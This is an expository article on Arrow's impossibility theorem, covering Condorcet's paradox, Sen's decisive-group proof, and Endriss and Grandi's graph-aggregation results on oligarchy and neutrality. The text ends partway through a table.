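# Arrow's theorem as a special case of a general impossibility result: how the Pareto principle and independence lead to oligarchy or dictatorship

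## What Arrow's theorem says

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a central result of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions based on their members' preferences. It concerns procedures that combine all voters' rankings of some options into a single group ranking. Suppose there are three or more options and a procedure meets two modest-looking conditions. First, if all voters prefer one option to another, the group ranking places that option higher. Second, the group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two. Then either the procedure fails to return a consistent ranking for some combination of ballots, or one particular voter always gets his or her way.

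The economist Kenneth Arrow found the theorem while he was a graduate student. He published it in 1950 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, made it the core of a book a year later, and received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), earlier writers on voting had studied the properties of particular procedures. Arrow instead started from a set of properties and asked which procedures have them. Others have since generalised the theorem. For example, *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) derives it from a theorem about combining directed graphs.

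### Rankings, profiles and graphs

An alternative is an option to be ranked, such as a candidate, a policy, or a way of dividing income. The set of alternatives and the finite set of voters are fixed throughout. A profile consists of one ranking from each voter, and an aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective ranking to every possible profile, including those that never occur. If three voters rank three alternatives without ties, each voter has six possible rankings, so an aggregation rule must specify a collective ranking for each of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles.

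Arrow allowed ties. He described a voter's preferences by the relation "x is at least as good as y" and required this relation to be a weak order, which means that it is reflexive (every alternative is at least as good as itself), complete (of any two alternatives, at least one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). A voter strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. A linear order is a weak order without ties between different alternatives. There are 13 weak orders of three alternatives, six of them linear, so with ties the three voters have 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

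Such a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Arrow left this out on purpose because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

A ranking can also be represented as a directed graph, with a vertex for each alternative and an edge (x,y), drawn as an arrow from x to y, whenever x is at least as good as y. The ranking "A first, then B, then C" has the edges (A,B), (B,C) and (A,C), plus a loop from each vertex to itself. A tie between two alternatives gives edges in both directions, and a strict preference gives an edge in only one. Completeness means that at least one edge connects any two vertices. Transitivity means that if there are edges from x to y and from y to z, there is also an edge from x to z. Aggregating preferences then means deciding which edges belong in the collective graph.

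### Condorcet's example

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that the obvious way to decide, by majority vote on one pair of alternatives at a time, can go wrong. In one example, voter 1 ranks the alternatives A, B, C from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. The table lists the voters who have each edge, leaving out the loops.

| Edge | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
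|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (B,A) | no | yes | no | no |
| (B,C) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (C,B) | no | no | yes | no |
| (C,A) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (A,C) | yes | no | no | no |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle and not a ranking. It also leaves the group with nothing to choose, since for each alternative there is another that two of the three voters prefer.

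Only 12 of the 216 tie-free profiles produce a cycle. In these, each voter holds a different one of the three rankings above, or each holds a different one of the three reversed rankings. But an aggregation rule has to work for every profile, so one failure is enough to rule it out.

### Arrow's conditions

Majority voting meets Arrow's other conditions. When voters can be indifferent, x is collectively at least as good as y if at least as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x.

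The Pareto principle requires that if every voter strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks strictly above y in the collective ranking. Majority voting satisfies it, because x then beats y unanimously. Other rules violate it. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* describes a society that always reverses one member's preferences, because the others find that member's opinions unacceptable. If everyone, including that member, prefers c to d, society ranks d above c. A rule that always returns the ranking A, B, C, whatever the ballots, also violates the principle when everyone prefers B to A.

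Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that if every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x against y is the same in both. Majority voting also satisfies IIA, since the count for x and y does not depend on any third alternative.

The Borda count violates independence. Under this method, each ballot gives points by position, and the totals determine the collective ranking. With four alternatives, a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, and voters 2 and 3 both rank them B, A, C, D. A collects 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and B collects 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so B beats A. Now voter 1 changes their ballot to A, C, D, B. Every voter still ranks A against B as before, but B falls to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 points and A wins with 10. Independence also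 interests people who worry about tactical voting, because voter 1 has helped A win by misreporting B's rank.

Arrow argued for IIA with a story about an election in which a candidate dies after the polls close. He thought one should clearly strike the dead candidate's name from each ballot and determine the winner from what is left. He gave an example in which the Borda count violates this. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With four points for first place down to one for last, x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If we strike out y, whom every voter ranks below x, and score the remaining candidates from three points down to one, x and z tie at 7. This is a good argument against the Borda count, but it doesn't quite illustrate IIA. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it is natural to suppose that everyone's preferences stay the same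 in Arrow's story while a candidate drops out. IIA instead concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of candidates.

A voter is a dictator, in Arrow's sense, if for every profile and every two alternatives x and y, whenever that voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking places x strictly above y. Arrow requires that there be no dictator. Majority voting has none, because in Condorcet's profile the majority overrules each of the three voters on one pair: voter 1 on A against C, voter 2 on A against B, and voter 3 on B against C. The simplest rule with a dictator takes one voter's ranking as the collective ranking. Voter 1 is also a dictator under a rule that follows voter 1's strict preferences and turns to voter 2 only where voter 1 is indifferent.

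Unrestricted domain requires the rule to return an outcome for every possible profile of weak orders. Majority voting can avoid cycles if we drop this condition and allow only certain profiles. Suppose three bears choose between cold, warm and hot porridge. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Papa ranks hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks cold, warm, hot; Baby ranks warm, hot, cold. The majority ranks warm first, then hot, then cold. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences along a common line, majority voting always returns a ranking. Condorcet's profile cannot arise among the bears because nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the middle option last, whereas in Condorcet's profile each alternative comes last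 on somebody's ballot. So majority voting defined only for single-peaked profiles meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

Whether to require the full domain depends on the problem. If the alternatives are ways of dividing a pie among people known to be selfish, there is little point in requiring a rule that can also handle altruists. The domain also affects what dictatorship means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. He is therefore never on the losing side, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, though he only follows others. This cannot happen with an unrestricted domain, because a dictator must then prevail even in profiles where everyone else disagrees.

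### The theorem, and the case of two alternatives

In the now standard form of Arrow's theorem, with a finite number of voters and at least three alternatives, any aggregation rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and IIA and always returns a weak order has a dictator. In 1950 Arrow derived the Pareto principle, as a first step, from IIA and two other assumptions. One was that an alternative never falls in the collective ranking because voters have moved it up in their own rankings, and the other was that no collective preference is ruled out in advance whatever the voters want.

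The theorem needs all five demands, because for each one there is a rule that fails it and meets the other four. Majority voting fails only the demand that the result always be a weak order. A rule that always returns the ranking A, B, C fails only the Pareto principle, and the Borda count (with tied alternatives sharing their points) fails only IIA. A rule that copies one voter's ranking fails only the ban on dictators, and majority voting among the bears fails only unrestricted domain.

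Condorcet's cycle is thus an instance of a more general problem. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) states the theorem as the result that unrestricted domain, unanimity, IIA and the absence of a dictator together force a preference cycle. The cycle arises because, if a complete relation is not transitive, there are alternatives x, y and z with x at least as good as y, y at least as good as z, and x not at least as good as z. By completeness, z is then strictly better than x, which completes the cycle.

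With two alternatives, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. There is only one pair to compare, and each possible result (x above y, y above x, or a tie) is a weak order, so transitivity cannot fail. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi 2021) presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for two alternatives and an odd number of voters with no ties in their rankings, majority voting is the only rule that always picks a single winner, is symmetric between voters and between alternatives, and never drops a winner because a voter has moved it up.

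Three alternatives form three pairs. If there are no ties, the three pairwise decisions can combine in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. A rule that decides each pair separately must avoid both cycles in every profile, although no single pairwise decision is wrong in itself.

### Which properties survive aggregation

The collective graph must be a weak order, which means it must be reflexive, transitive and complete. Endriss and Grandi call a rule collectively rational with respect to a property if the collective graph has the property whenever all the voters' graphs have it. Any rule that keeps the edges common to all voters preserves reflexivity, because a reflexive graph contains every loop. Transitivity and completeness are harder, and simple rules tend to preserve one but not the other.

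Suppose the number of voters is odd and the collective graph contains an edge when more than half of the voters have it. This graph is complete, because every voter has at least one of the edges (x,y) and (y,x), so the two cannot both fall short of a majority. But it need not be transitive, as Condorcet's example shows. If the collective graph instead contains only the edges that all voters have, it is transitive. When it contains (x,y) and (y,z), every voter has both edges and therefore, by transitivity, has (x,z), so the collective graph contains (x,z) too. But this graph is incomplete whenever two voters rank a pair in opposite ways, because it then has no edge between those two alternatives.

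Endriss and Grandi show that this second rule is typical of what transitivity permits. Suppose a rule decides each edge solely by which voters have that edge (a somewhat stricter demand than IIA when voters may have ties), keeps every edge that all voters have, and adds none that no voter has. If the rule preserves transitivity and there are at least three alternatives, then it is an oligarchy, meaning that there is a fixed group of voters such that an edge between two different alternatives enters the collective graph exactly when every member of the group has it. This result does not require completeness. If the collective graph must also be complete, the group can have only one member, the dictator, because two members could rank x and y in opposite ways, which would leave no edge between x and y.

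## The classical proof through decisive groups

Most textbooks prove Arrow's theorem differently from Endriss and Grandi, without using oligarchies. They consider groups of voters whose shared preference determines the social ranking of a pair of alternatives, show that a group with this power over one pair has it over every pair, and then shrink such a group until only one voter, the dictator, remains. The economist Amartya Sen gave the argument its standard form in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, building on a proof by Arrow. According to the economist Susumu Cato, most proofs of the theorem take this approach.

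The proof assumes all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. Below, x > y > z stands for a ballot that ranks x strictly above y and y strictly above z, and "outsiders" are the voters outside the group under discussion.

### Decisive and semi-decisive groups

A group is decisive for x over y if society ranks x strictly above y whenever every member of the group strictly prefers x to y, whatever outsiders prefer. It is semi-decisive for x over y if society ranks x strictly above y whenever every member of the group strictly prefers x to y and every outsider strictly prefers y to x. Sen called groups with this weaker power "almost decisive".

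Every decisive group is semi-decisive, but a semi-decisive group need not be decisive, because a group that wins against unanimous opposition can lose against weaker opposition. Grossi mentions rules under which an option wins when an odd number of voters support it. With three voters, two alternatives and no ties in the voters' rankings, such a rule always picks exactly one winner. Voter 1 then wins alone against the other two but loses if voter 2 joins voter 1, because two is even. So voter 1 is semi-decisive but not decisive.

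Semi-decisiveness is useful because a single profile can establish it. Suppose that in one profile all members of a group G strictly prefer x to y, all outsiders strictly prefer y to x, and x comes out strictly above y in the social ranking. By IIA, x then comes out strictly above y in every profile with the same division of opinion on the pair. Establishing decisiveness directly would require considering every way the outsiders might rank the pair.

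### Field expansion

The main lemma is that if a group G is semi-decisive for x over y for just one pair, then G is decisive for every pair. Sen called this field expansion.

Let z be any third alternative. To see that G is decisive for x over z, take any profile in which all members of G strictly prefer x to z. Now move y, and nothing else, on every ballot. Members of G put y between x and z, and outsiders put it above both. This leaves every voter's ranking of x against z untouched, so the outsiders may rank those two in any way, ties included. The new profile looks like this:

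| | x and y | y and z | x and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of G | x > y | y > z | x > z |
| Outsiders | y > x | y > z | anything |
| Collective ranking | x above y | y above z | x above z |
| Reason | G is semi-decisive | Pareto | transitivity |

Moving y changed nobody's ranking of x against z, so by IIA society also ranks x strictly above z in the original profile. We assumed only that G's members prefer x to z in that profile, so G is decisive for x over z.

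In this argument, unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule is defined at the altered profile, Pareto places y strictly above z, transitivity combines this with the ranking of x above y, and IIA makes the resulting ranking of x and z independent of how individuals rank y. The argument does not use completeness of the collective ranking. If x is strictly above y and y strictly above z, transitivity makes x at least as good as z. If z were also at least as good as x, then z would be at least as good as y, because x is at least as good as y. This contradicts y's being strictly above z, so x is strictly above z.

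A symmetric argument replaces the winner of the pair instead of the loser. Take any profile in which all members of G strictly prefer z to y, and move only x, so that members of G rank it between z and y and outsiders rank it below both. Then z is socially ranked above x by Pareto, x above y by semi-decisiveness, and z above y by transitivity. So G is decisive for z over y.

Since a decisive group is also semi-decisive, these two moves can follow one another. *Arrow's impossibility result* sets out six applications that together cover every ordered pair among x, y and z:

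| Power G already has | Ballots of G's members | Outsiders' ballots | Power G gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | x > y > z | y above x and z | x over z |
| x over y | z > x > y | x below z and y | z over y |
| x over z | y > x > z | x below y and z | y over z |
| y over z | y > z > x | z above y and x | y over x |
| y over x | z > y > x | y below z and x | z over x |
| x over z | x > z > y | z above x and y | x over y |

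The bottom row returns to the pair where the argument started, but the group is now fully decisive over it, not just semi-decisive. The same moves suffice with more alternatives. To get from x over y to u over v, where all four are different, we replace y with v and then x with u.

The odd-number rule works for two alternatives but can produce a cycle with three. Suppose three voters apply it to every pair from x, y and z, with the ballots x > y > z, y > x > z and y > z > x. Only voter 1 prefers x to y, so x beats y. All three prefer y to z, so y beats z. Transitivity then requires x to beat z, as voter 1 prefers. But two voters, an even number, prefer x to z, so z beats x.

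*Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* (Gammie, 2026) carries out Sen's proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Gammie reports that the main complication in this part was making Sen's appeals to IIA precise. The program also requires a complete ballot for each voter, so Gammie ties all the alternatives that the argument ignores at the bottom. A proof on paper can achieve the same by moving one alternative and leaving the rest of each ballot unchanged.

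### Group contraction

Now let G be a decisive group with at least two members, and split it in any way into two non-empty parts, D1 and D2. Consider a profile in which the voters rank three of the alternatives as follows:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| D1 | x > y > z |
| D2 | y > z > x |
| Outsiders, if there are any | z > x > y |

Everyone in G prefers y to z, so y is strictly above z in the collective ranking. In that ranking, either y is also strictly above x, or x is at least as high as y.

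If y beats x, then D2 has prevailed against everyone else, since D1 and the outsiders prefer x to y. D2 is therefore semi-decisive for y over x by IIA, and decisive for every pair by field expansion.

If x is at least as good as y, then x is strictly above z by transitivity, since y is strictly above z. Only the members of D1 prefer x to z, so D1 is semi-decisive for x over z, and field expansion again makes it decisive for every pair. In either case, a smaller group inside G is decisive.

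With three voters, one in each row, this is Condorcet's profile. Majority voting, under which any two voters are decisive, escapes the conclusion only because it returns a cycle. If a rule always returns a ranking and lets voters 1 and 2 together decide every pair, then one of them must overrule the other two voters on some pair in this profile.

The claim that "either y beats x, or x is at least as good as y" depends on the completeness of the collective ranking. If the ranking could leave x and y uncompared, neither half of the claim would need to hold. This is the only place in the proof where the completeness of the collective ranking matters, and it is easy to miss. *Arrow's impossibility result* infers without comment that if one alternative cannot beat another, the other is at least as good. Goldman (1998), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, gives the reason, "since R must be complete",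 where R is the collective ranking.

Without completeness, the contraction can stop before it reaches a dictator. This happens with the rule that keeps only the edges common to all voters. Suppose there are two voters, with the ballots x > y > z and y > z > x. They agree only that y is above z, so the collective graph has no edge between x and either of the others. The contraction stops at a decisive group of two, with no dictator, although the rule satisfies Pareto and IIA and always returns a transitive relation. Declaring a tie wherever an edge is missing makes the relation complete, but it is no longer transitive, because x is at least as good as y, as the argument requires, and y is above z, yet x is tied with z instead of strictly above it.

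Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, replace transitivity and completeness with a weaker assumption that still suffices. This assumption, negative transitivity, concerns only strict preference and says that if x is not strictly above y, and y is not strictly above z, then x is not strictly above z. Equivalently, if y is strictly above z, then every other alternative x is strictly below y or strictly above z. These outcomes make D2 and D1 decisive, respectively, so the contraction follows immediately. Negative transitivity also implies that strict preference is transitive, which is all that field expansion requires.

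Negative transitivity is weaker than Arrow's requirement that social preference be complete and transitive. Suppose x ties with y and y ties with z, while x and z are not comparable. This relation is neither complete nor transitive, yet it is negatively transitive because it contains no strict preferences. Holliday and Kelley derive their theorem from Arrow's by treating every missing comparison as a tie. Under negative transitivity, this produces a weak order with the same strict preferences, so Arrow's dictator for the new rule is also a dictator for the old one. The classical proof therefore uses completeness only for its effect on strict preference. Arrow's conclusion still holds when a rule leaves some pairs uncompared, provided that filling those gaps with ties would yield a ranking.

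### Do the outsiders matter?

*Arrow's impossibility result* notes that the contraction does not need the outsiders' ballots, but leaves the reader to check this. The check requires one more application of IIA.

Suppose D1 is not decisive for x over z. Then there is a profile in which all of D1 strictly prefer x to z but, by completeness, z is collectively at least as good as x. We keep every voter's ranking of x against z from that profile and reposition y on each ballot. Members of D2 put y above both x and z. Members of D1 put y above z, and may put it above, below or level with x. Voters outside G put y wherever they like. All of G now prefer y to z, so y is strictly above z in the collective ranking. Since z is still at least as good as x, y is strictly above x. This holds however D1 and the voters outside G rank y against x, so D2 is decisive for y over x.

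This version needs field expansion only for groups already decisive for one pair, so it doesn't use semi-decisiveness. The usual version has a simpler profile but needs the extra definition, and a careless reader can confuse semi-decisiveness with decisiveness. UC San Diego's *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011), lecture notes that follow Sen and exclude ties, defines only decisive groups. In the contraction, however, it shows only that D1 or D2 wins when everyone else disagrees, and then calls that subgroup decisive. The notes' own proof of field expansion closes this gap, because it starts from profiles in which every outsider opposes the group and so also covers semi-decisive groups.

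### From the whole electorate to one voter

The Pareto principle makes the group of all voters decisive for every pair. Whenever a decisive group has more than one member, contraction yields a smaller decisive group. Since the number of voters is finite, repeated contraction ends with a single voter who is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense. If each round splits the group in half and keeps a decisive half, ten rounds are enough to get from a thousand voters to one.

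Sen's 1970 proof reaches a single individual in one step. It picks the smallest group that is semi-decisive for any pair, separates one member from the others, and applies the cyclic profile with the alternatives relabelled. If the others prevailed, they would form a smaller semi-decisive group, contradicting the choice of the smallest. So the single member prevails, and the smallest group can have had only that member. Gammie's computer-checked proof makes explicit that this step needs a finite electorate. With infinitely many voters, one could keep finding smaller groups forever without reaching an individual. The set of alternatives can be infinite, since the argument considers only three at a time.

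The Pareto principle must be stated for strict preference here. Goldman's formula requires only that x be collectively at least as good as y whenever every voter finds x at least as good as y. This is too weak, because a rule that ties all alternatives in every profile satisfies the formula and IIA, always returns a weak order, and has no dictator. Goldman's verbal explanation and the proof use the strict version.

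### How the proof reached this form

Arrow's theorem was false as he stated it in the 1951 edition of his book. He required only that the voters be able to rank some set of three alternatives in every possible combination, not that the rule handle every profile of all the alternatives. The mathematician Julian Blau pointed out the error in 1957.

Dictatorship need not follow when the permitted profiles are restricted, as an example with five alternatives shows. Suppose a, b and c form one block and d and e another. In every permitted profile, each voter ranks one whole block above the other, and all voters agree on which block is higher. Within the blocks they may have any preferences. Let the collective ranking follow the agreed order of the blocks, voter 1's ranking of a, b and c, and voter 2's ranking of d and e. This rule respects unanimity and IIA and always returns a weak order, and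 the voters can rank a, b and c in every combination. Yet no voter is a dictator, since voter 1 decides only the ranking of a, b and c, and voter 2 only that of d and e. Field expansion cannot extend voter 1's power to d and e, because no permitted ballot puts d between a and b.

Blau repaired the theorem by strengthening its assumptions. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but objected that the revised theorem needed much stronger assumptions than Arrow's and seemed to lose much of its practical significance. The proof above suggests that this loss was limited. The proof never specifies how voters rank more than three alternatives at once, so it works whenever voters can rank every set of three in all possible combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this assumption, the free triple property,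 among the weaker domain conditions under which versions of the theorem hold. Arrow had mistakenly required it of only some triple instead of every triple.

In the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow (1963) left the original text in place and added a commentary, "Notes on the Theory of Social Choice, 1963". The restated theorem requires the rule to handle every profile and assumes the Pareto principle directly, where Arrow had earlier derived it from other conditions. Later authors mean this version when they refer to Arrow's theorem, and Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), uses it too.

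Sen's 1970 book closely followed Arrow's 1963 proof. Its two lemmas are that a semi-decisive individual is a dictator and that such an individual exists, and Gammie checked both by computer. The version with field expansion for groups and contraction in steps comes from Sen's later work, including a 1995 proof that he called very short and elementary. Cato describes a proof that works directly with a smallest semi-decisive group, without field expansion as a separate lemma. Other proofs use a single pivotal voter instead of decisive groups.

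## Winning coalitions, and why transitivity makes them the same for every pair

The classical proof tracks which groups of voters can impose a strict preference. Endriss and Grandi work with single edges instead. For each edge, they list the winning coalitions, which are the sets of voters whose support is enough for the rule to accept that edge. They then prove that a rule that preserves transitivity must have the same winning coalitions for every pair of alternatives.

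### Voters who submit graphs

In Endriss and Grandi's setting, every voter submits a directed graph, which is a set of edges, on the same finite set of vertices. Three vertices allow nine edges, six between different vertices and three loops, so there are 2⁹ = 512 graphs, of which only 13 are weak orders. An aggregation rule assigns a collective graph to every profile of graphs, including graphs that make no sense as preferences. Collective rationality requires the collective graph to be a weak order only when every voter has submitted one.

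An edge can represent a preference, one argument's attack on another in a debate, or one person's influence on another. The definitions below are the same in each case.

Endriss and Grandi presented a first version of this framework at a workshop in Kraków in 2012. Their 2014 conference paper, *Collective Rationality in Graph Aggregation*, introduced three "meta-properties", which are features of properties such as transitivity, and derived a general impossibility theorem from them. The full account, with separate theorems for oligarchies and dictatorships, went online in 2016 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2017.

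### Independence, unanimity and groundedness

The supporters of an edge are the voters whose graphs contain it. Independence of irrelevant edges (IIE) requires that if an edge has the same supporters in two profiles, the rule accepts it in both or rejects it in both. This is Arrow's independence condition applied to edges, although it is somewhat stricter when voters may have ties.

One of Endriss and Grandi's "successor-approval" rules, which treat each vertex as a small election, violates IIE. For each vertex x, it accepts the edges starting at x that have the most supporters. Suppose voter 1 submits the edges (x,y) and (x,z), and voter 2 submits only (x,z). The rule accepts (x,z), which has two supporters, and rejects (x,y), which has one. If both voters then drop (x,z), the rule accepts (x,y) because it no longer has a competitor, although its only supporter is still voter 1.

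Of the other two axioms, unanimity requires the rule to accept every edge that all voters support, and groundedness requires it to reject every edge that no voter supports. Endriss and Grandi regard both as uncontroversial. They consider independence much harder to satisfy but very useful where it holds, because the rule can then decide each edge separately.

### Lists of winning coalitions

A coalition is any set of voters, including the empty set. A coalition C wins an edge if the rule accepts that edge whenever exactly the members of C support it.

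IIE holds exactly when each edge has a fixed list of winning coalitions, and the rule accepts the edge if and only if the set of its supporters is on that list. If IIE holds, the rule makes the same decision about an edge in every profile where exactly the members of C support it. C is on the list if that decision is to accept the edge, and off the list otherwise. Conversely, if each edge has such a list, then any two profiles with the same supporters for an edge lead to the same decision about it, as IIE requires.

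The word "exactly" matters because a larger coalition that includes C may lose an edge that C wins. With three voters, the majority rule accepts an edge with at least two supporters, and the unanimity rule accepts only an edge that all three support. The odd-number rule accepts an edge with an odd number of supporters, so a single voter wins an edge but a pair that includes that voter loses it.

| Supporters of the edge | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Odd-number rule |
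|---|---|---|---|
| None | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| One voter | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Two voters | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| All three | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The winning coalitions of the majority rule are {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. The unanimity rule has only {1,2,3}. The odd-number rule has {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2,3}, but no pair.

Unanimity puts the coalition of all voters on every list, and groundedness keeps the empty coalition off every list, as the table shows in its bottom and top rows. With three voters, the axioms don't restrict the six coalitions in between, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible lists for each edge. Three alternatives have six edges between different alternatives, and IIE lets each edge have its own list, so there are 64⁶ combinations, or almost 69 billion.

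### Rules that treat pairs differently

Each of the three rules in the table uses one list of winning coalitions for all edges, but voters may have good reasons to use different lists for different edges. Suppose three voters choose between the status quo s and a reform r, and they want to make change difficult. Their rule accepts (r,s), "the reform is at least as good as the status quo", only if all three support it, but accepts (s,r) if at least one does. Then (r,s) has one winning coalition and (s,r) has seven.

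This rule satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness, and it returns a weak order whenever the voters submit weak orders. If it rejects (r,s), some voter does not consider r at least as good as s. That voter must support (s,r), so the rule accepts (s,r). The result is therefore complete, and with only two alternatives, a reflexive and complete relation is transitive.

A rule is neutral if every edge between two different vertices has the same winning coalitions. Loops may have different winning coalitions, but this makes no difference for rankings, because every voter's ranking includes all loops. The status quo rule is not neutral.

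In voting theory, neutrality usually means instead that renaming the alternatives in every ballot renames them the same way in the result. Endriss and Grandi show that a rule can be neutral in this sense and still treat two edges with identical support differently. One of their examples keeps the edges common to all voters, except that when these edges form a line from one vertex to a second and on to a third, it deletes the second edge of the line. This rule violates IIE. Under IIE, the two senses of neutrality agree for edges between different vertices, because some renaming turns any such edge into any other, and a rule that ignores names must then have the same list of winning coalitions for both.

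### Contagious properties

Endriss and Grandi derive neutrality, which is not one of Arrow's conditions, from a feature of transitivity that they call contagiousness. Roughly, a property is contagious if, under suitable circumstances, a graph that has the property and contains one edge must also contain an adjacent one.

The exact definition begins with two edges. Let P be a property of graphs, and let S⁺ and S⁻ be two sets of edges with no edge in common. These sets are the side conditions, and we consider only graphs that have property P, contain every edge in S⁺ and contain no edge in S⁻. P is contagious from (x,y) to (z,w) if some choice of S⁺ and S⁻ meets two requirements:

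1. Every graph under consideration that contains (x,y) also contains (z,w).
2. At least one graph under consideration, E₀, does not contain (z,w), and at least one, E₁, contains (x,y).

By the first requirement, E₀ cannot contain (x,y) either, and E₁ must also contain (z,w). A voter who respects P and the side conditions can therefore accept both edges or neither. Endriss and Grandi call the second requirement a richness condition. Without it, we could put (z,w) into S⁺, and the first requirement would hold trivially. But then every voter would have to support (z,w), and we could not use any profile to tell which coalitions win it.

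A property is contagious, without further qualification, if the spread follows at least one of three patterns for all triples of distinct vertices x, y and z:

- It spreads from (x,y) to (y,z), an edge that starts where (x,y) ends.
- It spreads from (x,y) to (z,x), an edge that ends where (x,y) starts.
- It spreads from (x,y) both to (x,z), which has the same start, and to (z,y), which has the same end.

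The last pattern needs both parts. If acceptance spread only between edges with the same start, it could not pass from an edge starting at x to one starting at y, so a rule could use different lists for different starting points.

The table gives an example of each pattern. The right Euclidean property requires an edge from y to z whenever x has edges to both y and z. The left Euclidean property requires an edge from z to x whenever x and z both have edges to y. Negative transitivity, in the form Endriss and Grandi use, requires that whenever there is an edge from x to y, every z has an edge from x or an edge to y.

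| Property | Side condition | Edge that (x,y) then forces |
|---|---|---|
| Right Euclidean | (x,z) is present | (y,z) |
| Left Euclidean | (z,y) is present | (z,x) |
| Transitivity | (y,z) is present | (x,z) |
| Transitivity | (z,x) is present | (z,y) |
| Negative transitivity | (z,y) is absent | (x,z) |
| Negative transitivity | (x,z) is absent | (z,y) |

The two rows for transitivity are two ways of writing the same property. Transitivity normally means that if (x,y) and (y,z) are both edges, so is (x,z). If we take (y,z) as given, this becomes "if (x,y), then (x,z)". So S⁺ contains only (y,z), and S⁻ is empty. We can take E₀ to be the graph whose only edge is (y,z), and E₁ to be the graph with the edges (x,y), (y,z) and (x,z). Both are transitive, so the richness condition holds.

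The other form takes an edge (z,x) as given. Since (z,x) and (x,y) together require (z,y), we get "if (x,y), then (z,y)". Here S⁺ and E₀ each contain only (z,x), and E₁ contains (z,x), (x,y) and (z,y). Transitivity is therefore contagious by the last of the three patterns.

Transitivity never uses S⁻, but negative transitivity does, because it forces an edge only if another edge is missing. *Aggregating Relational Structures* (2019) extends the same pair of sets to relations among more than two items, defining contagiousness between lists of vertices instead of edges.

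### The Neutrality Lemma

By the Neutrality Lemma, a rule on three or more vertices is neutral if it satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness and preserves a contagious property. The proof shows that a coalition that wins on one edge also wins on the next.

Suppose P is contagious from edge e to edge f, and coalition C wins e. Let the members of C submit the graph E₁ and all other voters submit E₀. Every voter then supports all edges in S⁺, and no voter supports any edge in S⁻. The members of C support both e and f, and no other voter supports either.

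The collective graph contains every edge in S⁺ by unanimity and no edge in S⁻ by groundedness. It contains e because C wins e, and it has property P because all the voters' graphs have it and the rule preserves P. By the first requirement in the definition of contagiousness, the collective graph must then contain f. Only the members of C support f, so C wins f by IIE.

With transitivity, S⁻ is empty, so this argument does not need groundedness. Unanimity gives the edge that all voters share, and the conclusion then follows by transitivity.

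One such step shows only that every coalition that wins e also wins f, and f might have further winning coalitions. To show that the lists are equal, we need to get back to e. For transitivity, Endriss and Grandi follow a coalition along the chain

(x,y) → (z,y) → (z,x) → (y,x) → (y,z).

The steps alternately replace the start and the end of the edge. Two more steps of the same kind, to (x,z) and back to (x,y), complete a circle through all six edges between x, y and z. Every coalition on one list is also on the next list around the circle, so all six lists are the same.

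If there are more than three alternatives, we can get from (x,y) to a pair (u,v) that shares no alternative with it by replacing x with u and then y with v. *Impossibility Theorems* (Endriss 2019), lecture slides on the classical version, does this in a single profile, in which the members of C rank u > x > y > v and all others rank y > v > u > x. Every voter then puts u above x and y above v. If the collective ranking puts x above y, it must also put u above v, by the Pareto principle and transitivity, even though only C's members rank u above v.

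### The same proof with rankings

The graph E₀ used above for transitivity has only one edge, so it is not a ranking. The proof of Arrow's theorem needs profiles in which every voter submits a weak order, as in the following example, which uses rankings without ties.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 together win (x,y) against voter 3. Let voters 1 and 2 submit z > x > y and voter 3 submit y > z > x. All three put z above x, so the collective graph contains (z,x). Exactly voters 1 and 2 support (x,y), so the graph also contains (x,y). By transitivity it contains (z,y). Voter 3 ranks y above z, so only voters 1 and 2 support (z,y), and by IIE they win it in every profile where they alone support it.

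Next, voters 1 and 2 submit z > y > x, and voter 3 submits y > x > z. All three put y above x, so the collective graph contains (y,x) by the Pareto principle. It also contains (z,y), because voters 1 and 2 win that pair, so by transitivity it contains (z,x). Only voters 1 and 2 support (z,x), so by independence they win it as well.

The table shows the whole circle for any coalition C:

| Edge that C wins | Ballots of C's members | Ballots of all others | Edge that all support | Edge that C wins as a result |
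|---|---|---|---|---|
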